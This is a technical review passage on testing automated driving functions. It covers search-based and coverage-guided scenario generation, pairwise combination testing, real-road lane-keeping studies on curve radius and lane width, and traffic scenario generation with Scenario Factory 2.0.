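A search finds failures quickly, but it does not measure how often the function fails. A program selected Frenilla's roads because failure was likely, so BeamNG.AI's 64% failure rate on them depends on the selection as much as on the driver.

A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. If a tester draws 1,000 roads independently from a known distribution and the car passes on all of them, the failure rate on that distribution is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, by the same formula used for test kilometres. After 1,000 search steps without a failure, no such calculation is possible, because each road depended on the results of earlier ones. The program may have tried only one family of harmless bends.

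Failures can also come from roads that are rare in practice. Frenilla accepts any curve with a radius of at least 10 m, and the car may drive at up to 70 km/h between curves. At that speed, a car needs a curve radius of at least 126 m to stay within the Aachen limit of 3 m/s². Few road authorities would allow 70 km/h on a road with 10 m curves, but a driver that knows the whole road in advance should still slow down for them, so a failure there can be a real fault even if the road is unlikely.

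Developers of these tools have responded to near-duplicates by rewarding variety, with mixed results. Müller multiplied each road's fitness by how much it differed from the rest of its generation, but neither diversity nor the number of episodes changed significantly. *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (2021) describes roads as Bézier curves, so moving one control point changes the whole road. Two related tools, GABExplore and GABExploit, entered the 2021 competition. GABExplore started again from new random roads after every failure. Given enough time, it could find more varied failures, but in many of the two-hour runs it found one or none. GABExploit kept its roads and found more than 100 failures in some five-hour runs and none in others.

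Road design rules can exclude unlikely roads, as the motorway guidelines do for Ponn and colleagues, but they have to match the function's operational design domain. A minimum radius of 720 m would exclude every turn that AsFault can build, since its pivots are at most 50 m away. This would not matter when testing a motorway function, but it would hide most of the weak spots of a function that also drives in towns.

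Testers can also combine search with systematic variation. A search finds one road on which the car leaves its lane, perhaps a bend of 60 m radius after a long straight. An engineer then writes a template for this bend and varies its radius, its lane width and the length of the straight in even steps. Runs on the resulting maps show where the failures begin, as they did for the critical radius in the second Aachen experiment, and give a failure rate for a defined set of roads. They also show whether the failures found by the search are separate problems or instances of the same one.

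## Does covering more situations find more faults? The York experiment

A search for failures keeps returning to the kinds of road on which the car has already done badly. Testers who aim for coverage instead divide the situations a vehicle might meet into a finite number of cells and try to run at least one test in each, including cells where they expect nothing to go wrong. Researchers at the University of York tested the seemingly obvious assumption that this finds more kinds of fault.

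### Sorting situations into cells

Situation coverage is the share of cells that a test set has reached. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) proposed it in *Situation coverage* for robots that work without close human supervision. Code coverage can miss a whole kind of situation. If a program's developers never thought of snow, the program has no lines for snow, and tests can run every line without including a snowy road.

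Their example is a car at junctions. A program rounds the direction of each road to north, south, east or west, so a junction has or lacks a road in each of four directions. This gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 shapes, including bends and dead ends. Combining these with four types of road user (cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians) gives 60 cells. The car fills a cell when it deals with that type of road user at a junction of that shape.

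The number is small because the rounding discards most of the road's geometry. The program treats a side road at 60° to the main road the same as one at 90°. It would round a side road at 40° to the main road's direction, merging the two and losing the junction. Alexander and colleagues suggest 8 or 16 directions for real use, but 8 directions give 1,020 cells and 16 give 262,140.

One test per cell is enough only if the car behaves the same way throughout the cell, or at least fails in the same way. Alexander and colleagues call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis. The second Aachen experiment shows how it can be false. In lanes 3.5 m wide, the function failed on left curves with a radius below about 177 m. If a cell covers radii from 100 to 200 m and the tester picks one at random, there is a 23% chance that the car passes and the tester wrongly marks the whole cell as safe.

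Alexander and colleagues therefore want testers to justify their cells, for instance by pointing to what has caused trouble for similar vehicles. They also warn that a program can fill every cell with tests too easy to reveal anything. Much depends on what counts as filling a cell. For a cell that combines a lorry with a crossroads, a lenient rule needs only a map containing both, while a strict one needs the car to meet the lorry at the crossroads, which is harder to arrange in advance.

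### 216 cells and seven faults

Hawkins and Alexander wrote a simple traffic simulation for *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) to compare situation coverage with random testing. Each map has straight roads, T-junctions, dead ends, parked cars and moving cars. The simulated car follows road markings, detects obstacles with a laser scanner and looks for a target on the map. A drive counts as an accident if the car hits something, leaves the road or crosses the centre line without good reason.

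They defined the cells by three distances:

- from the car's start to the target
- from the target to the nearest obstacle
- from the target to the junction before it

Each of the three distances has six levels, which gives 216 cells. Building a map for a particular cell would have been difficult, so the program generates up to 20,000 maps at random and checks which cell each belongs to. If the cell is empty, it simulates the map. Otherwise it discards the map.

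Hawkins and Alexander wrote 20 deliberate faults into the car's software and used the seven that were easiest to trigger. Two slightly misplace the point the car steers towards, and three weaken its detection of road markings. The last two affect overtaking. In one, the car stops turning towards its next point. In the other, it looks for obstacles only in the direction it is facing and not where it is about to go. The program drove every selected map seven times, with a different fault switched on each time.

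For comparison, a random generator made maps in the same way but simulated all of them. Both methods received the same computing time. This is fairer than giving them the same number of maps, because the coverage method also takes time to generate and discard thousands of maps. Without such a baseline, a tester can't tell whether a method helped find a fault or any set of tests would have found it. Hawkins and Alexander repeated the whole comparison five times.

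| Average result | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps simulated | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells filled | about 80% | 36% |
| Faults found by the whole set | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |

The random generator was more likely to fill some cells than others. If all 216 had been equally likely, 218 random maps would have filled about 137 of them, but they filled only about 78. The coverage-guided maps more than doubled the coverage but were only slightly better at revealing faults, and both methods found every fault. Random testing produced more drives that revealed a fault, about 980 against 860, because it ran more maps in the same time.

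The small advantage came mostly from the two overtaking faults. Coverage-guided maps revealed each of them 16 percentage points more often, compared with 3 to 6 points for the other five faults. Hawkins and Alexander attribute this to drive length. One of the three distances forces the program to include maps with a faraway target, and a car that drives further overtakes more often. Drive length blurred the results of the Xi'an experiment in the same way.

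In a second test, they varied the number of candidate maps from 200 to 2,500, which raised coverage from 38% to 68%. Coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in the share of drives that revealed a fault (r² = 0.168). However, this share is a poor measure of the benefit of coverage, because filling another cell adds a different map to the set but not necessarily a harder one. The number of distinct faults found would be a better measure, but these faults are so easy to find that the count would probably reach seven almost at once.

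### Why better software might give a different result

The faults were easy to find because the car's software was simple. About a third of the drives included an accident even with no deliberate fault switched on, so harder faults would have been hidden by the car's ordinary crashes. The 13 faults that Hawkins and Alexander left out might have been a better test, because random testing tends to miss faults that need several conditions at once.

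The ordinary crashes also distort the scores. If the faulty code ran and the car then crashed for an unrelated reason, the program still recorded the fault as found. Suppose the faulty code ran on every drive but never caused a crash. With an accident in a third of the drives, the average map would still be credited with finding 2.3 of the seven faults. Some of the maps credited with all seven may be ones where this car crashes anyway. Longer drives also leave more time for unrelated crashes, which might explain part of the advantage of coverage.

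Another weakness is that the cells are defined by three distances that all concern the target, with no measure of junctions, traffic or overtaking manoeuvres. Two maps in the same cell can have completely different roads, so filling a new cell did not guarantee a new kind of situation. Defining cells by the number of parked cars on the route would have targeted the overtaking faults directly.

Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to be more useful for mature software and more detailed simulations. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

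### Later studies at a T-junction

Tahir and Alexander (2021) moved the comparison to the more realistic CARLA simulator in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*. The car under test approaches a T-junction while another car crosses its path. It detects the other car with a camera and a neural network, and brakes if the other car comes too close. The cells consist of 12 combinations of start and destination for the two cars, and six levels for each of eight weather and road conditions, such as fog and friction. The program counts how often it has used each value and makes rarely used values more likely in the next test.

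They drove 100 tests per method without a deliberate fault and 100 with each of three faults in the detection software.

| Fault | Failures, coverage-guided | Failures, random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Demands too much certainty before it accepts a detection | 58 | 69 |
| Ignores cars away from the centre of the image | 51 | 54 |
| Brakes only for cars that are extremely close | 37 | 40 |

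Random testing caused more failures with every fault. The largest difference, 11 failures, has a standard error of about 7, so it could be due to chance, but the results don't favour coverage.

Tahir and Alexander argue that the benefit of their method is more trustworthy failure rates for individual situations, because it tests all 12 about equally often. Random testing gave some situations a failure rate of 100%, which they attribute to tests being spread unevenly. More trustworthy rates help an engineer looking for weak spots, but the advantage is modest at this scale. With 100 drives, each situation gets about eight, and a failure rate of 30% measured over eight drives has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

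Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that these faults were still too easy to find, so they repeated the experiment with milder ones. The unaltered car accepts a detection at a probability of 0.70 or higher. The earlier fault raised this threshold to 0.95, and the new one to 0.80. Coverage again did no better than random testing. With the fault that delays braking, the coverage-guided tests produced fewer failures than they did on the unaltered car. A car that brakes later should not crash less, so chance probably affected the counts about as much as the fault did.

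Choosing situations by risk exposed faults much more often than choosing them at random in *Targeting the Right Situations* (Proma, 2026), which tested the control software of a drone that flies through underground mines. Rules written from expert knowledge give each situation a risk score, with high values for dark, narrow tunnels, and the testing program runs only situations that score above 0.7. Each method was run ten times on each of five faults. The risky situations exposed a fault in 48 of 50 runs (96%), against 12 of 50 (24%) for random situations. One fault appeared in all ten risky runs and in none of the random ones.

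This method deliberately covers less of the space. Its success suggests that knowing which cells are difficult helps more than filling all the cells evenly. However, a dark, narrow tunnel may make a drone crash even if its software has no deliberate fault, and Proma reports no flights with the unaltered software in the same tunnels. The filter would also miss any fault that appears only in easy conditions.

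None of these experiments varied road shape the way a road template does. The 2019 York maps have only straight roads, and the two CARLA studies used a single type of junction. The experiments are therefore indirect evidence for tests like those in Aachen, where the engineers knew from the start which road parameters they cared about.

### Covering pairs of values

The 12 situations and eight conditions in the CARLA experiments make about 20 million combinations. The program reached good coverage in 100 drives only because it counted each condition separately, so it could test dense fog and a slippery road many times without ever testing them together. Combination testing instead counts combinations of values from different parameters. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), researchers use either scenario coverage or combination testing to show that a test set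 is adequate.

Suppose an engineer varies four parameters of a left curve, with three values for each: the radius (100, 150 or 200 m), the lane width (3.5, 3.75 or 4.0 m), the spiral length (20, 40 or 60 m) and the length of the straight before the curve (50, 100 or 200 m). Testing every combination takes 3⁴ = 81 runs. The four parameters form six pairs, each with 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of values, so there are 54 value pairs to cover.

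The engineer could start from one road and change one parameter at a time, as the first Aachen experiment did. This takes nine runs, one for the starting road and two for each parameter. For any two parameters, these runs cover the starting pair of values, two pairs that change only the first value, and two that change only the second. That is five of the nine possible pairs, or 30 of the 54 pairs across all parameters. The following nine runs cover all 54.

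| Run | Radius | Lane width | Spiral | Straight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 m | 3.5 m | 20 m | 50 m | Fails |
| 2 | 100 m | 3.75 m | 40 m | 200 m | Fails |
| 3 | 100 m | 4.0 m | 60 m | 100 m | Passes |
| 4 | 150 m | 3.5 m | 40 m | 100 m | Fails |
| 5 | 150 m | 3.75 m | 60 m | 50 m | Passes |
| 6 | 150 m | 4.0 m | 20 m | 200 m | Passes |
| 7 | 200 m | 3.5 m | 60 m | 200 m | Passes |
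| 8 | 200 m | 3.75 m | 20 m | 100 m | Passes |
| 9 | 200 m | 4.0 m | 40 m | 50 m | Passes |

The last column is based on the assumptions that the function fails below the critical radii from the second Aachen experiment (about 177, 118 and 86 m for the three lane widths) and that the other two parameters make no difference. Under these assumptions, three of the nine runs fail. An engineer who starts from a radius of 200 m and a lane width of 4.0 m and changes one parameter at a time would see no failures, because the narrowest lane is safe at 200 m and the tightest radius is safe in a 4.0 m lane.

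Several parameters change between any two runs, which makes the cause of a failure less obvious. Runs 2 and 4 both have a 40 m spiral, so the spiral might look like the cause. The engineer can find out by starting from a failed run and changing one parameter at a time.

Random testing does better in this example than one might expect:

| Method | Runs | Pairs covered (of 54) | Triples covered (of 108) |
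|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter at a time | 9 | 30 | 28 |
| Random values | 9 | about 35 on average | about 31 on average |
| Pairwise | 9 | 54 | 36 |
| Three-way | 27 | 54 | 108 |
| Every combination | 81 | 54 | 108 |

Nine random runs cover more pairs on average than nine runs that change one parameter at a time, and thirty random runs cover about 52 of the 54. This helps explain why random testing is hard to beat when a fault needs only one or two conditions and the budget allows hundreds of runs. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that random testing does worse than other methods when failures are rare, and mentions Latin hypercube sampling as an improvement for small samples. This method divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses each slice once.

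Pairwise tests can still miss a failure that needs three conditions, such as a tight curve, a narrow lane and a short spiral. The nine runs contain only a third of all triples. Engineers have to decide how many conditions to combine, and the number of runs needed rises quickly as they combine more. With ten parameters at ten values each, covering all pairs takes at least 100 runs, all triples at least 1,000, and all groups of four at least 10,000.

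*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs was enough to find more than 90% of software failures. Those studies looked at software in general, and neural networks may be sensitive to more complicated combinations, so the paper uses combination testing together with other methods.

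*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used combination testing to find faults in a full driving function, Apollo 6. The program first rules out impossible combinations, then picks scenarios that add as many new combinations as possible. For each scenario, it chooses a random piece of map that fits the description, so the exact shape of the road is left to chance. In the tests, Apollo failed to make some simple right turns, accelerated uncomfortably and drove dangerously in places. The method won a testing competition with more than 110 entrants.

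### When is coverage high enough?

Alexander and colleagues set two conditions for a useful coverage measure. Testers must be able to calculate a percentage, and 100% must be attainable in practice. Test kilometres fail the first condition because there is no total to divide by, and the share of all possible maps tested fails the second.

*Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* converts test distance into a number of scenarios and so avoids percentages. Amersbach and Winner, who proposed the conversion, stress that everyone involved has to accept the criterion, which is easier if it follows from a distance that experts already know. However, requiring a certain number of scenarios does not ensure variety. In the York experiment, the random set had more maps but filled fewer than half as many cells.

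A scenario database offers another way to measure coverage. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, sort recorded traffic into scenario categories, such as a car cutting in, and attach tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". Their tag-based measure is

Coverage(n) = (1 / (n · |L| · |C|)) · Σ min(n, N(L, C))

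where |L| is the number of tags, |C| the number of categories, and N(L, C) the number of recorded scenarios in category C with tag L. The sum runs over all combinations of tag and category. Each combination counts in full once it has n examples, and further examples add nothing.

They applied it to more than 200,000 scenarios from German motorways, using 10 categories and 18 tags, which make 180 cells. Every cell has at least 12 examples, so coverage is 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, coverage calculated from their published counts is about 96.6%. The shortfall comes almost entirely from lane changes by the car itself, which are rare in the recordings, so a tester would need to record more of these next.

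All the recordings in the same data come from six places on motorways, and none of the 18 tags describes the road. A database can therefore reach 100% coverage without containing any tight curves. De Gelder and colleagues suggest separate sets of tags for road types and weather, which would reveal such gaps.

Testers can also raise the score by changing the categories. In another of De Gelder and colleagues' measures, only about 75% of the recorded time belonged to any scenario. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise this to 100% without any new recordings. They don't say how much coverage is enough, and expect the answer to depend on the context.

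Weighted scores leave even more room for choice. *WM-Cov* (2026) combines the coverage of single values with that of pairs:

Coverage = α · (single-value coverage) + (1 − α) · (pair coverage)

In the left-curve example, changing one parameter at a time covers 100% of the single values and 56% of the pairs. The same nine runs score 78% with α = 0.5 and 96% with α = 0.9.

*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) scores scenario generators on six equally weighted aspects, each rated from 0.10 to 1.00. Two are road types and the complexity of the road layout. A generator with the lowest mark on both and full marks on the other four would still score 70 out of 100.

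Measures based on distance do not divide roads into cells, so they avoid counting two near-identical roads as different because they fall on either side of a boundary. The scoring of the 2023 tool competition may have had this flaw. *TSC2CARLA* (Borchers, Koopmann and colleagues, 2025) calculates the distances between the concrete scenarios in a test set to judge the set's quality before running any of them. Distance measures still require a decision about how to weigh parameters against each other, such as how many metres of curve radius count as much as ten centimetres of lane width.

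*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that no meaningful coverage criteria exist for automated vehicles, and that random testing cannot fill the gap however many miles are simulated. This is hard to dispute for public traffic as a whole, because nobody can list every relevant situation. But a road template is a much smaller space, so engineers can state its parameters and ranges in full and cover all pairs or triples of values. They can also check the uniformity hypothesis by driving a few extra maps inside a cell. If the results disagree, the cell is too large and they can split it.

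## Lane keeping on real roads

Nearly all the results so far come from simulators, where roads are usually flat and lane markings perfect. Many production cars can steer within a lane, using cameras to find the painted lines, so researchers can drive them on real curves and compare their limits with those found in simulation.

### The highest speed a car can hold in a curve

In the summer of 2017, a group at the Polytechnic University of Valencia tested a BMW 520d on 178 curves (García, Camacho-Torregrosa and Padovani Baez, 2020, *Examining the Effect of Road Horizontal Alignment*). The car had adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed, and a lane keeping assistant, which corrects the steering while the driver keeps hold of the wheel. A dashboard symbol turns from green to orange when the assistant cannot follow the lane markings, and the researchers counted each such change as a disengagement.

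They drove each curve more than ten times on average and covered over 2,000 km. They changed the cruise speed in steps of 10 km/h until they had bracketed the limit, then narrowed it down to within 2 km/h. They call the highest speed without a disengagement the automated speed. After they removed curves where something else, such as a hill or a slip road, had probably caused the disengagement, 132 values remained. For curves with a radius R of up to about 902 m, these values fit the formula

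v = 16.36 + 0.2299 R − 0.0001274 R²

with v in km/h and R in metres. For larger radii, v is 120 km/h. The formula explains 84% of the variation.

| Curve radius | Automated speed | Sideways acceleration at this speed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 57 km/h | 1.3 m/s² |
| 300 m | 74 km/h | 1.4 m/s² |
| 450 m | 94 km/h | 1.5 m/s² |
| 550 m | 104 km/h | 1.5 m/s² |
| 900 m | 120 km/h | 1.2 m/s² |

The values in the last column, calculated without the banking of the road, hardly change. The assistant therefore seems to reach its limit at a certain sideways acceleration, about half the reference value in the Aachen experiments. The researchers could not drive much faster than the speed limit, so the assistant may be able to take the widest curves faster than they measured.

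On curves with a radius below 170 m, the lane-keeping assistant did not work even at less than 50 km/h. A 170 m curve at 45 km/h requires a sideways acceleration of only 0.9 m/s², so a limit on sideways acceleration cannot explain this. The markings may leave the cameras' view, or the manufacturer may have programmed a minimum radius.

On curves with a radius below 450 m, the assistant's maximum speed is lower than the speed that 85% of drivers stay under, so many people drive these curves faster than the assistant can. García and colleagues checked the formula on 5.5 km of the CV-50, a rural road with 11 curves and a speed limit of 90 km/h. The formula predicted that the assistant would have trouble at 90 km/h on four curves in one direction and five in the other. The assistant was disengaged 35% of the time, and it worked on every curve where the formula predicted it would.

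### How narrow a lane can be

García and Camacho-Torregrosa (2020) tested the same BMW on lanes of different widths in *The Influence of Lane Width on Semi-Autonomous Vehicle Performance*. They drove it at least ten times along each of 81 straight lanes of a ring road in Valencia, at about 50 km/h in daylight and good weather. The lanes were between 2.28 and 3.80 m wide.

The driver always had to steer in lanes narrower than 2.50 m, and the system always worked in lanes wider than 2.75 m. The two outcomes were equally likely at 2.72 m. Between 2.50 m and 2.75 m, however, performance did not improve steadily with width. The system worked on six of ten runs in one lane 2.60 m wide, but failed on every run in many lanes just under 2.75 m. García and Camacho-Torregrosa suspect that a fixed feature, such as the pattern of the markings, added to the effect of width.

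They suggest two possible causes. If the cameras or software cannot process narrow lanes, every vehicle with this system would have the same lane-width threshold. If the system needs room to steer, wider vehicles would need wider lanes, and a lorry would need about 3.45 m. Testing the same system in a wider vehicle would show which explanation is right.

With its mirrors included, the BMW has 0.31 m of room on each side in a 2.75 m lane. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) calculates 0.668 m for a simulated Tesla in a 3.5 m lane. On straight roads, the BMW kept its lane with less than half that much room.

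### Rural roads with many curves

A later Valencia study tested whole stretches of road with many curves. For *A Bayesian approach to planning support on two-lane rural roads*, López, Moll and colleagues (2026) drove a 2018 Audi Q2 and a 2022 Volkswagen Tiguan in both directions along about 80 km of rural road. Both cars have lane centring, which steers continuously. They divided the roads into 33 sections and measured the share of each section's length over which the system stayed engaged.

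The curvature change rate of a road section is the sum of all its changes of direction divided by its length. It is measured in gon per kilometre, where 100 gon make a right angle. The systems were engaged for more than 90% of the length of sections below 100 gon/km, but for less than 25% above 400 gon/km. A road that curves continuously has a rate of 400 gon/km if its radius is 159 m. A road that also has straights needs tighter curves to reach the same rate.

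The figure for very winding roads is uncertain, because only two of the 33 sections exceed 400 gon/km. The systems disengage below 65 km/h. On the most winding section, where the average radius is about 101 m, driving at that speed produces a sideways acceleration of 3.2 m/s². Slowing down there for comfort would turn off lane centring, so some disengagements may be due to the minimum speed rather than an inability to steer.

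López and colleagues consider sections between 100 and 250 gon/km the most dangerous. The systems work on 60% to 90% of these sections, so drivers come to trust them and may react late when the systems stop working. The two cars did not differ significantly, although the Tiguan is four years newer and slows down for difficult curves.

### Slopes, wide lanes and road types in South Korea

*Analysis of Relationship between Road Geometry and Automated Driving Safety* (2022) covers more kinds of road because it was meant to find out where an automated transport service could run. Researchers tested an automated vehicle on 2,977 km of South Korean expressways and 77 km of other roads around the city of Sejong, and counted how often the vehicle touched or crossed a lane line.

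| Road type | Average distance between line crossings | Average distance between line touches |
|---|---|---|
| Expressway | 264 km | 8 km |
| Principal arterial road | 27 km | 27 km |
| Bus lane | 6 km | 4 km |
| Minor arterial road | 5 km | 4 km |
| Collector road | 2 km | 1 km |

On local roads, the markings were missing or so unclear that the test was impossible. The 77 km around Sejong include five road types, so some of these averages may come from only one or two events.

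For the expressways, the researchers used a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data by the feature that best separates dangerous sections from safe ones. Dangerous events were more common on tight curves and on long ones, but the vehicle usually handled a very tight curve if it was short. Uphill curves were more dangerous than flat or downhill ones. The Aachen maps are flat, so they cannot reproduce this difference.

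The vehicle also touched the lines repeatedly in unusually wide lanes. This fits Becker and colleagues' untested explanation for the higher sideways jerk in their widest lanes. It also means lane width has an upper limit as well as a lower one.

### Drifting outwards in curves

The Valencia and South Korean studies used only a few vehicles. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* analyses recordings from more than 60 car models, collected in Florida and from volunteers around the world. In curves, the cars drifted towards the outside by about 8 cm for every 0.01 per metre of curvature. Skilled human drivers tend to move slightly towards the inside instead.

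The same kind of drift could explain how the critical radius in the second Aachen experiment changed with lane width. However, the prototype would have had to drift about 42 cm for each additional 0.01 per metre of curvature, five times the production cars' average.

Some cars did far worse than the average. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 1.2 m to the right in a sharp left curve. *OpenLKA* (2025), which presents the dataset, reports deviations of almost 1.5 m on curves with a radius below 20 m.

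A likely cause is the limit that manufacturers place on how quickly the system may turn the steering wheel. On a spiral, the steering torque has to increase with the curvature. At constant speed v, the required rate is

dT/dt ≈ K v³ · d(1/R)/dx

where T is the torque, K is a constant for the car, and d(1/R)/dx is the change in curvature per metre of road. A car at 90 km/h needs to build up torque 3.4 times as fast as at 60 km/h on the same spiral. If the system can't keep up, the car runs wide at the start of the curve. This fits another observation in the dataset, that cars deviate by different amounts at the same curvature depending on whether they are entering or leaving the curve. Engineers can test for this limit by varying the length of the spiral in a road template.

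### When the dashboard gives no warning

The Valencia thresholds rely on the dashboard to show when the system stops working. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, examined how reliable such displays are, using 39,800 seconds of difficult driving in 13 models from Toyota, Hyundai and Honda. For each second, they compared the lane status on the dashboard with the driver's steering and with the confidence of an independent camera system observing the same road.

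The dashboard status read "not detected" in only an estimated 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to recognise. The share was 79% for Honda and below 50% for the other two makes. On sharper curves, the independent system's confidence dropped more often, but the dashboards as a group did not show lost lanes more often. In the riskiest seconds, the dashboard showed a detected lane, the independent system had low confidence, and the driver was not steering. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more than when both systems recognised the lane.

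A BMW's display may behave differently, but if it has the same weakness, the symbol may have stayed green on curves where the assistant was already working poorly. The true limits would then be stricter than the published ones. The opposite error is also possible, because only 30% of the "not detected" reports in the three makes occurred where the markings were hard to recognise. Recording the car's position in the lane during each pass would reveal both errors.

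### Simulated and measured limits

| Vehicle | Sign that it has reached its limit | Curve radius |
|---|---|---|
| Aachen prototype in CARLA, 3.5 m lane | Fails to complete the drive | about 177 m |
| BMW, below 50 km/h | Dashboard symbol turns orange | 170 m |
| BMW, 90 km/h | Dashboard symbol turns orange | about 416 m |
| More than 60 production models, mixed speeds | Risk of drifting at least 0.25 m rises significantly | about 167 m |

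Three of the four values are within 10 m of each other largely by coincidence. The prototype's critical radius falls to 86 m in a 4.0 m lane, and the BMW's limit more than doubles at 90 km/h. The signs also differ in severity. A car that drifts 0.25 m is still well inside a normal lane, and a driver whose assistant disengages continues to steer.

The field studies confirm that tight curves and narrow lanes cause trouble for lane keeping, and they identify speed as a third factor. The prototype's speed on the curves where it failed is unknown, so nobody can compare its limits with the BMW's at equal speed.

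The prototype is also hard to compare with the production cars because it took its lanes from a map, while faded markings and low contrast between paint and road are among the most common factors in the production cars' failures.

A direct comparison between simulation and real driving would need the same software on the same curves. García and colleagues have reconstructed the geometry of their 178 curves, so engineers could convert it into OpenDRIVE maps. They would also need a driving function that runs both in a car and in a simulator. Any difference in the results would then come from the simulation itself or from features that the maps leave out.

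### What a developer can do with a known limit

The simplest response is to slow down, as the driver model that Geller and colleagues tested does. The model's sideways acceleration threshold of 1.5 m/s² is close to the BMW's measured limit. With the Valencia formula, a car travelling at 90 km/h would slow to 74 km/h for a curve of 300 m radius. If the curve is 200 m long, this adds less than two seconds, not counting braking and accelerating. Slowing down does not help where the limit does not depend on speed, as for the BMW below a radius of 170 m, or where the car would fall below the system's minimum speed.

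A developer can also exclude difficult roads from the operational design domain. López and colleagues propose that sections below 100 gon/km are suitable for current systems. This rule would exclude about a third of the length of the roads they tested. García and Camacho-Torregrosa suggest storing lane widths in maps so that a car can compare them with its own limits.

*A Method of Selecting Automated Driving Service Sections Considering Spatial Influence Factors* (2025) uses past disengagements instead of measured limits. During ten months of an automated service in Seoul, vehicles switched from automated to manual mode thousands of times. Researchers divided the routes into 7.5 m squares, picked out those with the most switches, and looked for road features these squares share, to choose suitable roads elsewhere. The method needs no geometric model, but a feature that many of the squares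 share did not necessarily cause the switches.

If only some roads are too difficult, the car can drive round them. Lippert and Winner (2023), in *Capability-Based Routes for Development, Testing and Operation of Safe Automated Vehicles*, built this into a route planner based on Lanelet2. They divide the road network into lane segments and list what each one requires of the vehicle, such as giving way to traffic from a side road at a certain angle. The vehicle has a matching list of abilities that it has proved in tests. The planner then calculates the cost of each segment as

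total cost = ordinary cost + matching cost

The ordinary cost is the distance or travel time. The matching cost is zero if tests have shown that the vehicle can do everything the segment requires, and infinite otherwise. If the tests covered side roads at angles between 70° and 110°, a junction with a 60° side road that has priority would get an infinite cost, and the planner would choose the shortest route that avoids it. Lippert and Winner applied the method to a real road network and found that different junctions lead to different routes.

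They demonstrated it only for giving way at junctions, and one of their rules would be wrong for lane keeping. They assume that a vehicle tested on a road of a certain width can also handle narrower ones, because it has less area to watch. But narrower lanes can be harder to steer in, and the BMW managed lanes 2.75 m wide but not 2.50 m.

Their method also checks each parameter against its own range, which is too simple for curves because the smallest safe radius depends on lane width and speed. If a developer sets the limit for the narrowest lane, the planner will avoid many curves with wider lanes that the car could drive, but a limit set for the widest lane will let the planner send the car into curves with narrow lanes where it fails. A template test that varies radius, lane width and speed together would produce a table of safe combinations in which the planner could look up each curve.

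## Other ways to choose scenarios: traffic, recorded driving and real maps

A table of safe combinations of radius, lane width and speed shows which curves a driving function fails on. It does not show how often a car meets such a curve, and it leaves out other road users. To fill these gaps, testers can keep the road fixed and vary the traffic, draw scenarios from recorded driving, copy real roads from a map, or plan long virtual routes through a whole region.

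### Varying the traffic on a fixed road

Finkeldei, Thees and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Factory 2.0*, combine several programs for generating traffic into one open-source pipeline. They demonstrate it on the roads around their campus in Garching, near Munich:

1. The user picks a location. The program downloads the roads within 400 m from OpenStreetMap and converts them into eight small networks, including junctions and motorway sections.
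2. SUMO, a traffic simulator, fills these networks with random traffic.
3. The program searches the traffic for interesting manoeuvres, cuts out scenarios of 15 seconds and labels them.
4. It calculates the time to collision for the car under test. In one scenario, the car ahead slows down to turn right while the car under test drives straight on. The time to collision is 2.42 seconds, which Finkeldei and colleagues consider rather uncritical.
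5. An optimisation program changes the initial speed of the car under test, which cuts the time to collision to 0.17 seconds.
6. A traffic simulator replays the new scenario with models of human drivers. The time to collision rises to 0.87 seconds, a compromise between danger and realism.

A car braking at a rate a can avoid hitting a slower car ahead if the difference in speed is less than 2 × a × the time to collision. At 8 m/s², roughly the limit on dry asphalt, that difference is 139 km/h for a time to collision of 2.42 seconds, 50 km/h for 0.87 seconds and 10 km/h for 0.17 seconds. These limits assume that the car brakes at once and the car ahead keeps its speed. In the Garching scenario the car ahead is slowing down, so the real limits are lower, and a crash at 0.17 seconds may not be the driving function's fault.

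In *Generating Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Motion Planning Algorithms of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which includes the first Scenario Factory, Klischat set out to avoid scenarios where a collision is inevitable. He measures danger by the set of places the car could still reach safely, and his program changes the traffic to shrink this set. The set depends on the car's physics, not its software, so testers can use the same scenarios for any driving function.

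Version 2.0 also lets users choose how closely the simulated traffic should follow an existing scenario.

| Mode | What the simulator keeps from the original scenario |
|---|---|
| Resimulation | The time, position, speed, type and route with which each vehicle starts |
| Delay | The same, except that a vehicle enters later if it would start too close to another |
| Demand | How many vehicles per minute drive from each entrance to each exit |
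| Infrastructure | The overall traffic load, spread evenly over the entrances |
| Random | Only the road network |

In demand mode, the simulator counts the vehicles that used an entrance and divides that count by the scenario's duration to get the flow Q. For each new vehicle, it then draws a random number x between 0 and 1 and waits −ln(x)/Q before the vehicle enters. If ten vehicles entered in 60 seconds, x = 0.5 gives a wait of 4.2 seconds and x = 0.05 gives 18 seconds. Short waits are more common than long ones, so vehicles arrive in groups with gaps between them, as in real traffic.

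Resimulation lets an engineer run many similar scenarios after a failure to find out exactly when the failure occurs. In many of the tests, the simulated vehicles deviated from their recorded positions by about 10 m on average. Generating 60 seconds of traffic takes about 2 seconds, not including the time needed to run a driving function in it.

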